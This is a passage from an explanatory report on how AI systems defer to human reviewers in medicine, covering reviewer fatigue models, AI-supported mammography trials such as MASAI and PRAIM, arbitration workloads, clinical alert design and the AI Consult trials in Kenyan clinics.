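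All the fatigue in these tests was simulated, and no radiologist worked with FALCON. In what the paper calls a real-world study, the researchers applied a published curve for mammogram reading to images of colon tissue. In that curve, the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The simulated reviewers also tired in much the way the method assumes, and easy cases tired them as much as hard ones.

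Still, the mammogram curve suggests that the effect of fatigue can be large enough to matter. In the 1,000-case service, a rise of more than 3.3 percentage points in reviewers' error rate is enough for the 200 extra reviews to do harm. However, the mammogram curve shows a fall in correct recalls, which isn't the same as a rise in all errors.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites further evidence from real radiologists. In one study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In another, trainee radiologists got worse during each working day and partly recovered after a midday break, but recovered less as the week went on. FALCON's curve does not include this recovery after a break.

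Mou and colleagues' method learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular curve, and also uses feedback on whether their recent answers were right. The researchers tested it with accuracy curves from three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, it raised the joint accuracy of system and human by 0.9 to 3.3 points. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers per person the smallest could be due to chance. Because the replay used recorded answers, it doesn't capture how people respond to a deferral.

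Withholding all feedback reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from knowing how accuracy usually changes during a session. A service might get much of the benefit from a simple record of when its reviewers make mistakes, provided that the pattern stays similar from shift to shift. Feedback mattered more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues also found gains on chest X-rays, but they had exaggerated the simulated radiologists' drift to make differences between methods easier to see.

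They point out that this approach measures a reviewer's accuracy only on deferred cases. If the system stops deferring to a reviewer because she seems tired, it will have no data to show when she recovers. They suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could misuse the records to monitor individual workers.

### Finding the right load by trial

An operator could also try different workloads and see which gives the best results. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did this with their fictional hospital, where the best overall number of patients to leave to the human was 18 out of 20. Their method, CoMatch, repeatedly picks the number with the best average result so far, after adding a bonus for numbers it has rarely tried. They ran it on the recorded results of 6,400 tasks, eight from each participant, that left between five and 20 patients to the human.

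The best number of patients to give participants did not rise steadily with skill. It was 18 for the least skilled 40% and 15 for the middle fifth. The least skilled group did poorly with any number above ten, but the algorithm alone did slightly worse than they did, so giving them more patients risked little. Their higher number is therefore not evidence that they coped well with a heavy load.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain the decline after 18, because participants did the tasks in random order. Unfinished work is a more likely cause, since the software submitted it when time ran out and the researchers filled the gaps at random. The method also needs timely results to learn from, which is a problem for a screening service that may wait years to find out whether it missed a cancer.

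### A busy day can lower the standard of evidence

Suppose the 1,000-case service can do 300 reviews a day, just enough for its low and middle bands. One day 1,500 cases arrive in the usual mix, so the two bands contain 450 cases. A system that fills the available reviews starting with the riskiest cases will defer all 150 low-band cases and half of the 300 middle-band ones. It will answer the other 150 itself, each with a 10% risk of error, whereas on a 1,000-case day it answers nothing with a risk above 1%.

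The system now accepts weaker evidence when it decides a case itself. The reviewers might not notice, since they did 300 reviews and finished on time as usual. Errors rise from 22 to 27 per 1,000 cases, but many will be discovered later or never. Coverage rises from 70% to 80%, and a manager might welcome that.

Lykouris and Weng's rule loosens the standard in this way whenever the queue is long, and the fatigue-aware methods can do the same when a reviewer tires. There is a good case for both. If some cases must go without review, they should be the ones where review would help least, and a reviewer who is now worse than the system should not be deciding cases in its place. But sharing out the reviews well doesn't make the shortage acceptable, and somebody should have to decide whether 150 people will face a 10% risk of error instead of 5%.

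A service can force that decision by setting a maximum risk at which the system may answer, and keeping it the same on busy days. When too many cases exceed the maximum, managers have to find another way to handle them. These are the main options for the busy day:

| Response | Result | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the system answer | All 1,500 cases decided that day | 7.5 more errors than with full review |
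| Add reviewers | All 1,500 decided to the usual standard | 150 more reviews, or 20 for each error prevented |
| Delay 150 cases | All 1,500 decided to the usual standard, some of them late | Harm from waiting, and reviewers' time on a later day |
| Narrow the service to 1,000 cases | The usual standard for those it accepts | 500 people must go elsewhere |

Adding reviewers can cost more than the amount in the table. A service that employs enough people for 450 reviews a day will leave a third of that capacity unused on ordinary days. It could pay its usual reviewers to work overtime instead, but they might make more mistakes. If their average error rate over all 450 cases rose above 6.7%, the service would make more errors than if it had let the system answer the extra 150.

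Delay works only if reviewers have spare time later. This service normally uses all 300 of its daily reviews, so it would never clear the backlog. If it could do 330 a day, it would delay only 120 cases and could clear them in four ordinary days. The reviewers may be fresher by then, and the wait may not matter for a routine screening image, but a patient with suspected sepsis can't wait four days.

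Narrowing the service protects the people it accepts, but its error figures won't include those it turns away. If another doctor sees them promptly, turning them away mainly takes up that doctor's time. If nobody does, they may be worse off than if the system had answered, especially in the high band, where the system is right 99% of the time. A service might do less harm by excluding a type of case that produces many deferrals, such as images from a scanner its system reads badly. It could then free the same number of reviews while turning away far fewer people.

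## How much human reading has AI replaced in medical imaging, and at what cost?

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes read huge numbers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), nearly all of them normal, and often have too few people to read them. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) cite a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028 (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

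Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two people, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram independently. If both judge it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more readers look again and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In many programmes, readers also discuss the cases that both found suspicious. In Norway in 2024, radiologists discussed 72 of every 1,000 women screened, recalled 32 and found cancer in about six, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026).

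Breast-screening programmes can add AI in three main ways. With reader replacement, the AI replaces one of the two readers, and people arbitrate when the AI and the remaining reader disagree. With risk allocation, the AI's score determines whether one person or two will read a mammogram. With decision referral, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to radiologists. Only decision referral involves deferral. In the other two, a person still reads every mammogram, so the AI reduces the number of readings but doesn't decide any case alone.

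### A randomised trial of risk allocation

The strongest evidence is for risk allocation and comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). When its final results appeared in early 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

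A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to the review and meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026).

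Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted the readings in an earlier analysis of the trial, and the news site ecancer gives the numbers of cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
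| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, or a little over one per woman instead of a little over two. The reduction was measured in a working programme, which is rare in this field.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, so a higher rate would have been a clear warning that the programme had removed too many readings. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, which may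 be true, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

The rise in detection is hard to interpret. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 extra diagnoses. Apart from chance, these should be a mixture of cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening and slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but it leads to needless treatment when it finds harmless ones. Two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each kind.

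Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, has the same weakness. It rises with every additional cancer they find, even if that cancer is harmless. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

MASAI also tested two changes at once, because the software both allocated readers and marked suspicious areas. The marks may have made up for some of the missing second readings, so a programme that adopted only the allocation might not get the same results.

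### An AI system that abstained when it was unsure

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, classed 1.5% as highly suspicious, and abstained on the other 42%.

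In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, so the AI didn't replace any readings. Each radiologist could choose whether to use the software for a given examination. If a radiologist using it judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts marked cancers.

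The AI group consisted of the women for whom at least one radiologist used the software. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment because examinations were not randomly assigned to the AI and control groups. Radiologists could see in their worklists which examinations were tagged as normal, and some of them read those with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to replace their planned analysis. The recall rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group before adjustment (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), but slightly lower after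 it.

PRAIM's researchers adjusted for which radiologists read the examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal, and a series of checks supported the results, but some bias may remain. Among examinations without the normal tag, the AI had classed 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancers that were easy to see. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system. PRAIM's strength is its range, with 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine, but MASAI gives a more trustworthy estimate of the effect on detection.

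More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. They found 5.2 invasive cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 4.8 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

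### Leaving the confident cases unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. PRAIM's 56.7% reduction in workload comes from this scenario, and no clinic in the study achieved it.

The scenario looks good because radiologists found very little in the tagged examinations. They read all 262,055 of them twice, recalled 3,067 women and found 45 cancers. For each cancer found, there were about 11,600 readings and 67 recalls that found no cancer. Radiologists in the AI group took an average of 39 seconds to read a tagged examination, so finding each cancer took roughly 126 hours of reading.

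Whether those readings were over-deferral depends on how harmful it is to miss a cancer. Many people would think finding one early is worth 126 hours of radiologists' time. In a programme that can't recruit enough radiologists, it also depends on whether they could find more cancers by spending that time on other work.

The share of examinations tagged normal also overstates the time a programme would save. Examinations without the tag took longer to read, at 67 seconds on average, so the tagged 56.7% accounted for only about 43% of reading time. Even that figure is uncertain, because radiologists could see the tag and may have read faster because of it.

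Researchers had already tried decision referral on stored images. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a method that works with an existing diagnostic AI system. It learns from past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at a given score. CoDoC therefore allows for the clinician's mistakes as well as the AI's.

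Later work has concentrated on measuring the AI's uncertainty better. Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested this on 41,469 mammography examinations done in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a summary from the paper's publisher, their AI system gave each examination a probability of cancer and, because neural networks tend to be overconfident, a separate measure of uncertainty. The best measure was entropy, which is highest when the AI puts the chance of cancer in the most suspicious area near 50% and lowest when that chance is near 0% or 100%. When uncertainty was low, the AI decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

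The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. Radiologists would still have read 61.9% of examinations, and the AI would have decided the other 38.1%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and the detection rate 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. (HealthDay (2025) printed these rates as percentages, which would mean recalling almost a quarter of the women.)

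The uncertainty measure picked out the cases the AI was good at. When the AI was certain, it scored a randomly chosen examination with cancer higher than one without cancer 96% of the time, compared with 87% when it was uncertain. It was more likely to be uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. On the certain examinations, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers, while double reading found 88.9%. But the whole dataset contained only 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, and the test used half of it, so the study could have missed a modest loss of detection. The study was also a simulation based on radiologists' past readings, with the usual limits of that method.

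The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions with no radiologist involved, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add little work, because at these rates the AI would recall only four or five women per 1,000 on its own. But it wouldn't satisfy the much larger group of women whom the AI had cleared.

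The reduction in reading was smaller for prostate MRI. In *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025) ran 15 versions of a model on 1,612 scans from three hospitals. The AI decided the cases on which the versions agreed closely, and the simulation used the radiologist's original reading for the rest. The researchers would accept no loss of sensitivity, because men with missed cancers might go untreated, but they would accept some loss of specificity, which would mean more biopsies for men without significant cancer.

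If the hospitals accepted a loss of ten percentage points in specificity, the AI could decide 20% of scans at one hospital and 10% at another. The third had no statistically significant reduction in human reading. With a loss of only five points, none of the three hospitals had a significant reduction.

The accepted loss of ten points is large. At the hospital with the 20% saving, 514 scans showed no significant cancer, so that loss could mean up to 51 more false positives in exchange for 138 fewer readings. Few hospitals are so short of radiologists that they should risk a needless biopsy for every three readings they save. The radiologists at the third hospital were also already much better, with 95% sensitivity and 78% specificity, compared with 83% and 58% at the first. That left the AI less room to help, although with only 200 scans the test could have missed a real saving.

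### Work that moves to arbitration

Replacing one of two human readers with AI by definition halves the number of human readings before arbitration. But the AI and the remaining reader may disagree more often than two human readers do, and each disagreement needs arbitration.

Warren and colleagues tested an AI system from Google, which employs several of them, on past mammograms from two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI system's. Earlier studies had mostly simulated the arbitration too, but in this one 22 readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. Their decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

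| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary readings | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations, both centres | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |
| Arbitrations, centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations, centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

The centres differ because centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, while centre 2 also arbitrates cases that both readers want to recall. Centre 2 already did nearly three times as many arbitrations, so the same kind of AI made less difference there.

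The AI also couldn't handle 8.7% of the original 50,000 cases, for example because the woman had breast implants. Those cases would still need two human readers, which reduces the saving in ordinary readings from 50% to 46%.

The programme still saves reading time, because it avoids about 25 ordinary readings for every extra arbitration. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Under the same assumption, the counts in the table give a saving of about 34%. The arbitrators may also be different people from the ordinary readers, in which case they would have more work even though total reading time falls.

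After arbitration, the results were about the same with AI as with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity 96.8% with AI, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% without it. Sensitivity was low in both cases because Warren and colleagues also counted cancers found over the next 39 months, to see whether the AI could find them earlier.

Using AI somewhat increased the detection of cancers that later appeared between screenings, but arbitration removed most of the benefit. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of these cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrating readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would develop it. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women. In 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave the readers some reason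 to reject its advice. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly.

With AI in the workflow, arbitration prevented about 3,860 false alarms and missed about 117 cancers, or 33 false alarms prevented for each cancer missed. These results don't justify simply having readers defer to the AI more often. The readers did a useful job with evidence they often couldn't interpret, and Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the system might help.

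When AI replaces a human reader, the increase in arbitration depends on the cut-off above which the AI flags a mammogram. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, most of them simulations with past data, covering about a million examinations. In an Australian study, arbitrations rose by 305% at one cut-off and 113% at a higher one. In a Danish study, they rose by 78% and 38%.

In the Danish figures, the higher cut-off avoided about 11 arbitrations and six or seven recalls per 1,000 women, but radiologists and AI together found 0.4 fewer cancers. Each additional cancer found at the lower cut-off therefore required about 28 more arbitrations and 16 more recalls. Raising the cut-off to relieve the arbitrating readers is a form of loosening, because the AI then passes as normal some mammograms it would previously have flagged.

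AI doesn't always increase arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study of 55,581 women, replacing one reader with AI reduced arbitrations by 21%. Sossavi and colleagues found that arbitrations stayed about the same or fell in the studies of risk allocation and decision referral that reported them. Across studies of these two designs and others that let the AI clear low-risk cases, recalls fell by 11% on average and detection didn't change noticeably. That is a reason for a programme short of senior readers to prefer these designs to replacing a reader.

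### How much working time does this save?

Hovda and colleagues estimated that having AI do one of the two readings of each mammogram in Norway would save the radiologists involved 4.5% of their working time, because they spend most of it on other work. In 2024, radiologists filling the equivalent of 70.7 full-time posts read mammograms from 247,122 women. At a minute per reading, double reading took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of their total working time, and AI would halve that. The share spent on double reading ranged from 5% to 21% across centres, so a few would save much more than the average.

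The estimate favors AI in one respect, because Hovda and colleagues rounded up the average reading time of 41 seconds to allow for work that the software doesn't record. They also regard replacing one reader as the most that AI can currently do, because European guidelines recommend double reading and they understand the EU's AI Act to require human oversight. If the law later allowed AI to clear low-risk mammograms alone, the saving could be larger, but it couldn't exceed the 9% that reading takes up.

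The extra arbitrations in the London study would take about half of the time that AI saved on ordinary readings, if each case that went to discussion took the 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time that Hovda and colleagues allow. With the average times that the Norwegian software recorded, the extra arbitrations would take about a third.

Recalls matter even more because each one takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 ordinary readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if AI raised Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would take 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 that AI had saved. On their assumptions, a recall rate of about 4.9% would cancel out the whole saving.

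MASAI was far from that point. Its AI group needed about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women, which would save about 15 hours at one minute per reading. Among the first 80,000 participants, radiologists recalled about one more woman per 1,000 in the AI group than in the other group, which would use up one of those hours.

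## Which changes to clinical alerts have reduced interruptions safely?

A change to an alert system reduces interruptions safely if clinicians see fewer warnings and patients come to no more harm. Harm is harder to measure than the number of warnings because it would fall on patients whose warnings no longer appear, and few studies follow those patients. Hospitals have tried sorting alerts by severity, displaying them less intrusively, removing low-value ones, filtering them by patient context and raising the thresholds that trigger them.

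### Severity tiers and quieter displays

Software with severity tiers interrupts clinicians for the most dangerous problems and shows lesser ones less intrusively. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a study in which Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that checked prescriptions for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without.

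The hospitals weren't randomised, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The 100% rate may also mean that the software didn't let prescribers continue, in which case it is weak evidence that they paid attention. The rate measures how often prescribers accepted the alerts and doesn't show whether fewer patients were harmed.

Tiers help only if the top tier contains the right alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 interaction alerts graded "very severe" at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of those cases, so most of the top-tier interruptions were probably unnecessary.

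Grading drug interactions is hard partly because severity depends on the patient. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts did not agree on how many levels there should be, and that the companies that grade interactions usually know nothing about the patient and have to assume a generic case. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) also recommends tiers, but with a universal framework for grading severity and evidence.

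Making an alert non-interruptive can sharply reduce how often clinicians act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical model identified patients whom clinicians might screen for suicide risk. Some clinicians saw an interruptive alert and others a non-interruptive one. The rate of decisions to screen was 18 times higher with the interruptive version. Even so, clinicians documented a screening in only 22% of encounters with that version, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

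A hospital that switches to a quiet display should therefore expect clinicians to miss or ignore most of the warnings it moves there. That may be acceptable for a minor drug interaction but not for suicide risk. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* recommends making alerts more interruptive only as the problem becomes more critical, and considering what else the clinician is doing.

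### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult combines tiered alerts with a quiet display. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its medical-record software using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship.

The software sends the record to the model whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

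| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can change the decision or leave it as it was.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda chose these triggers. Officers had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the half-written note the officer had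 moved on to, which could set off a series of red alerts. Penda removed that trigger. It also added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

Penda set the severity thresholds mainly by rewording the model's instructions and adding examples of each alert colour. The examples ensured that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts too often. Penda considered these requests for more history reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too big a change in how officers wrote notes, so it chose a more lenient threshold. The gaps remained, but the software stopped interrupting officers about them. Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics couldn't do, which had no downside because officers could never have acted on those alerts.

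### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the officers at 15 clinics, chosen at random within each clinic. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The main results come from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

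| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Error rate if last response was red | If yellow | If green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The reductions are relative. In absolute terms, Korom and colleagues' figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

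The colours helped somewhat to distinguish visits with errors from those without for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green response for treatment. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of these errors are debatable. Still, an officer who assumed a green tick meant the treatment was right would often have been wrong.

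The pop-ups had little effect in the opening weeks, when 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red response, although only one group could see the responses. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached the officers, and showed each of them how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red alerts. The unresolved rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% lower afterwards. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the repairs and the coaching.

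Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response for any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Officers with the tool may have learned to give better care, or only to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. The physicians saw only the notes, so their ratings can't fully separate these explanations.

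AI Consult was a considerable burden. Even at the end of the study, at least a third of visits involved a pop-up. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

The study looked for harm and found no significant difference between the groups in how patients said they felt eight days later, though only about 40% of patients had answered. Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other. In three of the seven, the tool had given a red or yellow warning that could have prevented or reduced the harm. One of those three patients was an infant who died during the study's first month, when red alerts didn't always appear. In another three, the tool didn't suggest a safer alternative. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but 12 reports are too few to compare the groups.

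The authors worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the records. The blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but both companies had an interest in a good result.

### The 2026 randomised trial

A more independent test followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

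Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it.

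Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A panel of family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The researchers found no significant difference in antibiotic prescribing for patients with a fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

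The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. They dismissed a far smaller share of these alerts than hospital prescribers do of drug warnings, and nobody offered them incentives to respond during the trial. The panel nevertheless judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

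The trial suggests that the tool as a whole is unlikely to cause a large increase in treatment failure. It can't show which parts of the design helped, because it compared the entire tool with no tool, and not with a stricter threshold or a version that displayed red alerts quietly. The review of alerts covered only red ones, so it gives no information about problems that the tool marked green. Advice can also be appropriate without being important enough to interrupt someone.

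The trial's timing may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. The trial began four days after the quality-improvement study ended, in nearly all the same clinics, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks with the tool. If they had learned from it, they would have kept some of that benefit without it.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers, who also led the earlier study, hold stock options in Penda.

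### Removing alerts of little value

If clinicians respond less because most alerts are useless, removing the useless ones should make them pay more attention to the rest. The best test is a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched at different times, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Clinicians gave 12% fewer of these combinations with the new alerts, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. They also monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination, and stays in intensive care became shorter, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024).

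Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the new system added interruptions, so the 12% combines the effects of removing bad alerts and introducing good ones. It also counts only the combinations that still triggered an alert. The shorter stays suggest that patients didn't suffer overall, but they don't show whether any of the combinations that lost their alerts caused harm. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers published lists of which combinations need alerts and which don't, which other units can use as a starting point.

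Removing every interaction alert would be much riskier than removing only those that advise a change of dose. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that one alert in 11 justified a medical action that the physician hadn't taken, compared with one in 50 among the dose alerts. At those rates, a clinic that removed 1,100 interaction alerts at random would lose about 100 useful ones, compared with about 22 if it removed 1,100 dose alerts.

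These figures may understate how much the alerts help. In many cases, physicians were already monitoring the patient as the software advised, perhaps because they had learned to from earlier alerts. An alert that has changed physicians' habits can look useless in an audit, and a hospital might see its value only after removing it.

Hospitals may also keep bad alerts because administrators and clinicians judge them differently. In the qualitative study of hospital alerts, administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. Clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

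### Filtering by patient context

Context filters use facts about the patient to suppress warnings that don't apply. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, two types of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of those alerts, or about 19,000. The software searched for interacting prescriptions over too long a period, so it could warn about drugs the patient wasn't taking together. It also didn't use test results such as the QTc interval, a heart-tracing measurement that helps show whether certain drugs are dangerous for a patient. Using this information would remove false alarms without adding risk, as long as the records were accurate and up to date.

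Filtering alerts based on the clinician has weaker support. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites van der Sijs and colleagues' suggestion that software could tailor alerts to professional experience. But the same researchers warned against switching alerts off for experts, who also forget things and get distracted.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can withhold its prediction

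COMPOSER predicts sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other hospital data. It turns a patient's data into a compact numerical summary and compares it with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient doesn't resemble either group closely enough, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Faulty data, missing tests or an unusual patient can cause this. The comparison is a form of conformal prediction, used here to detect unfamiliar cases instead of listing possible answers.

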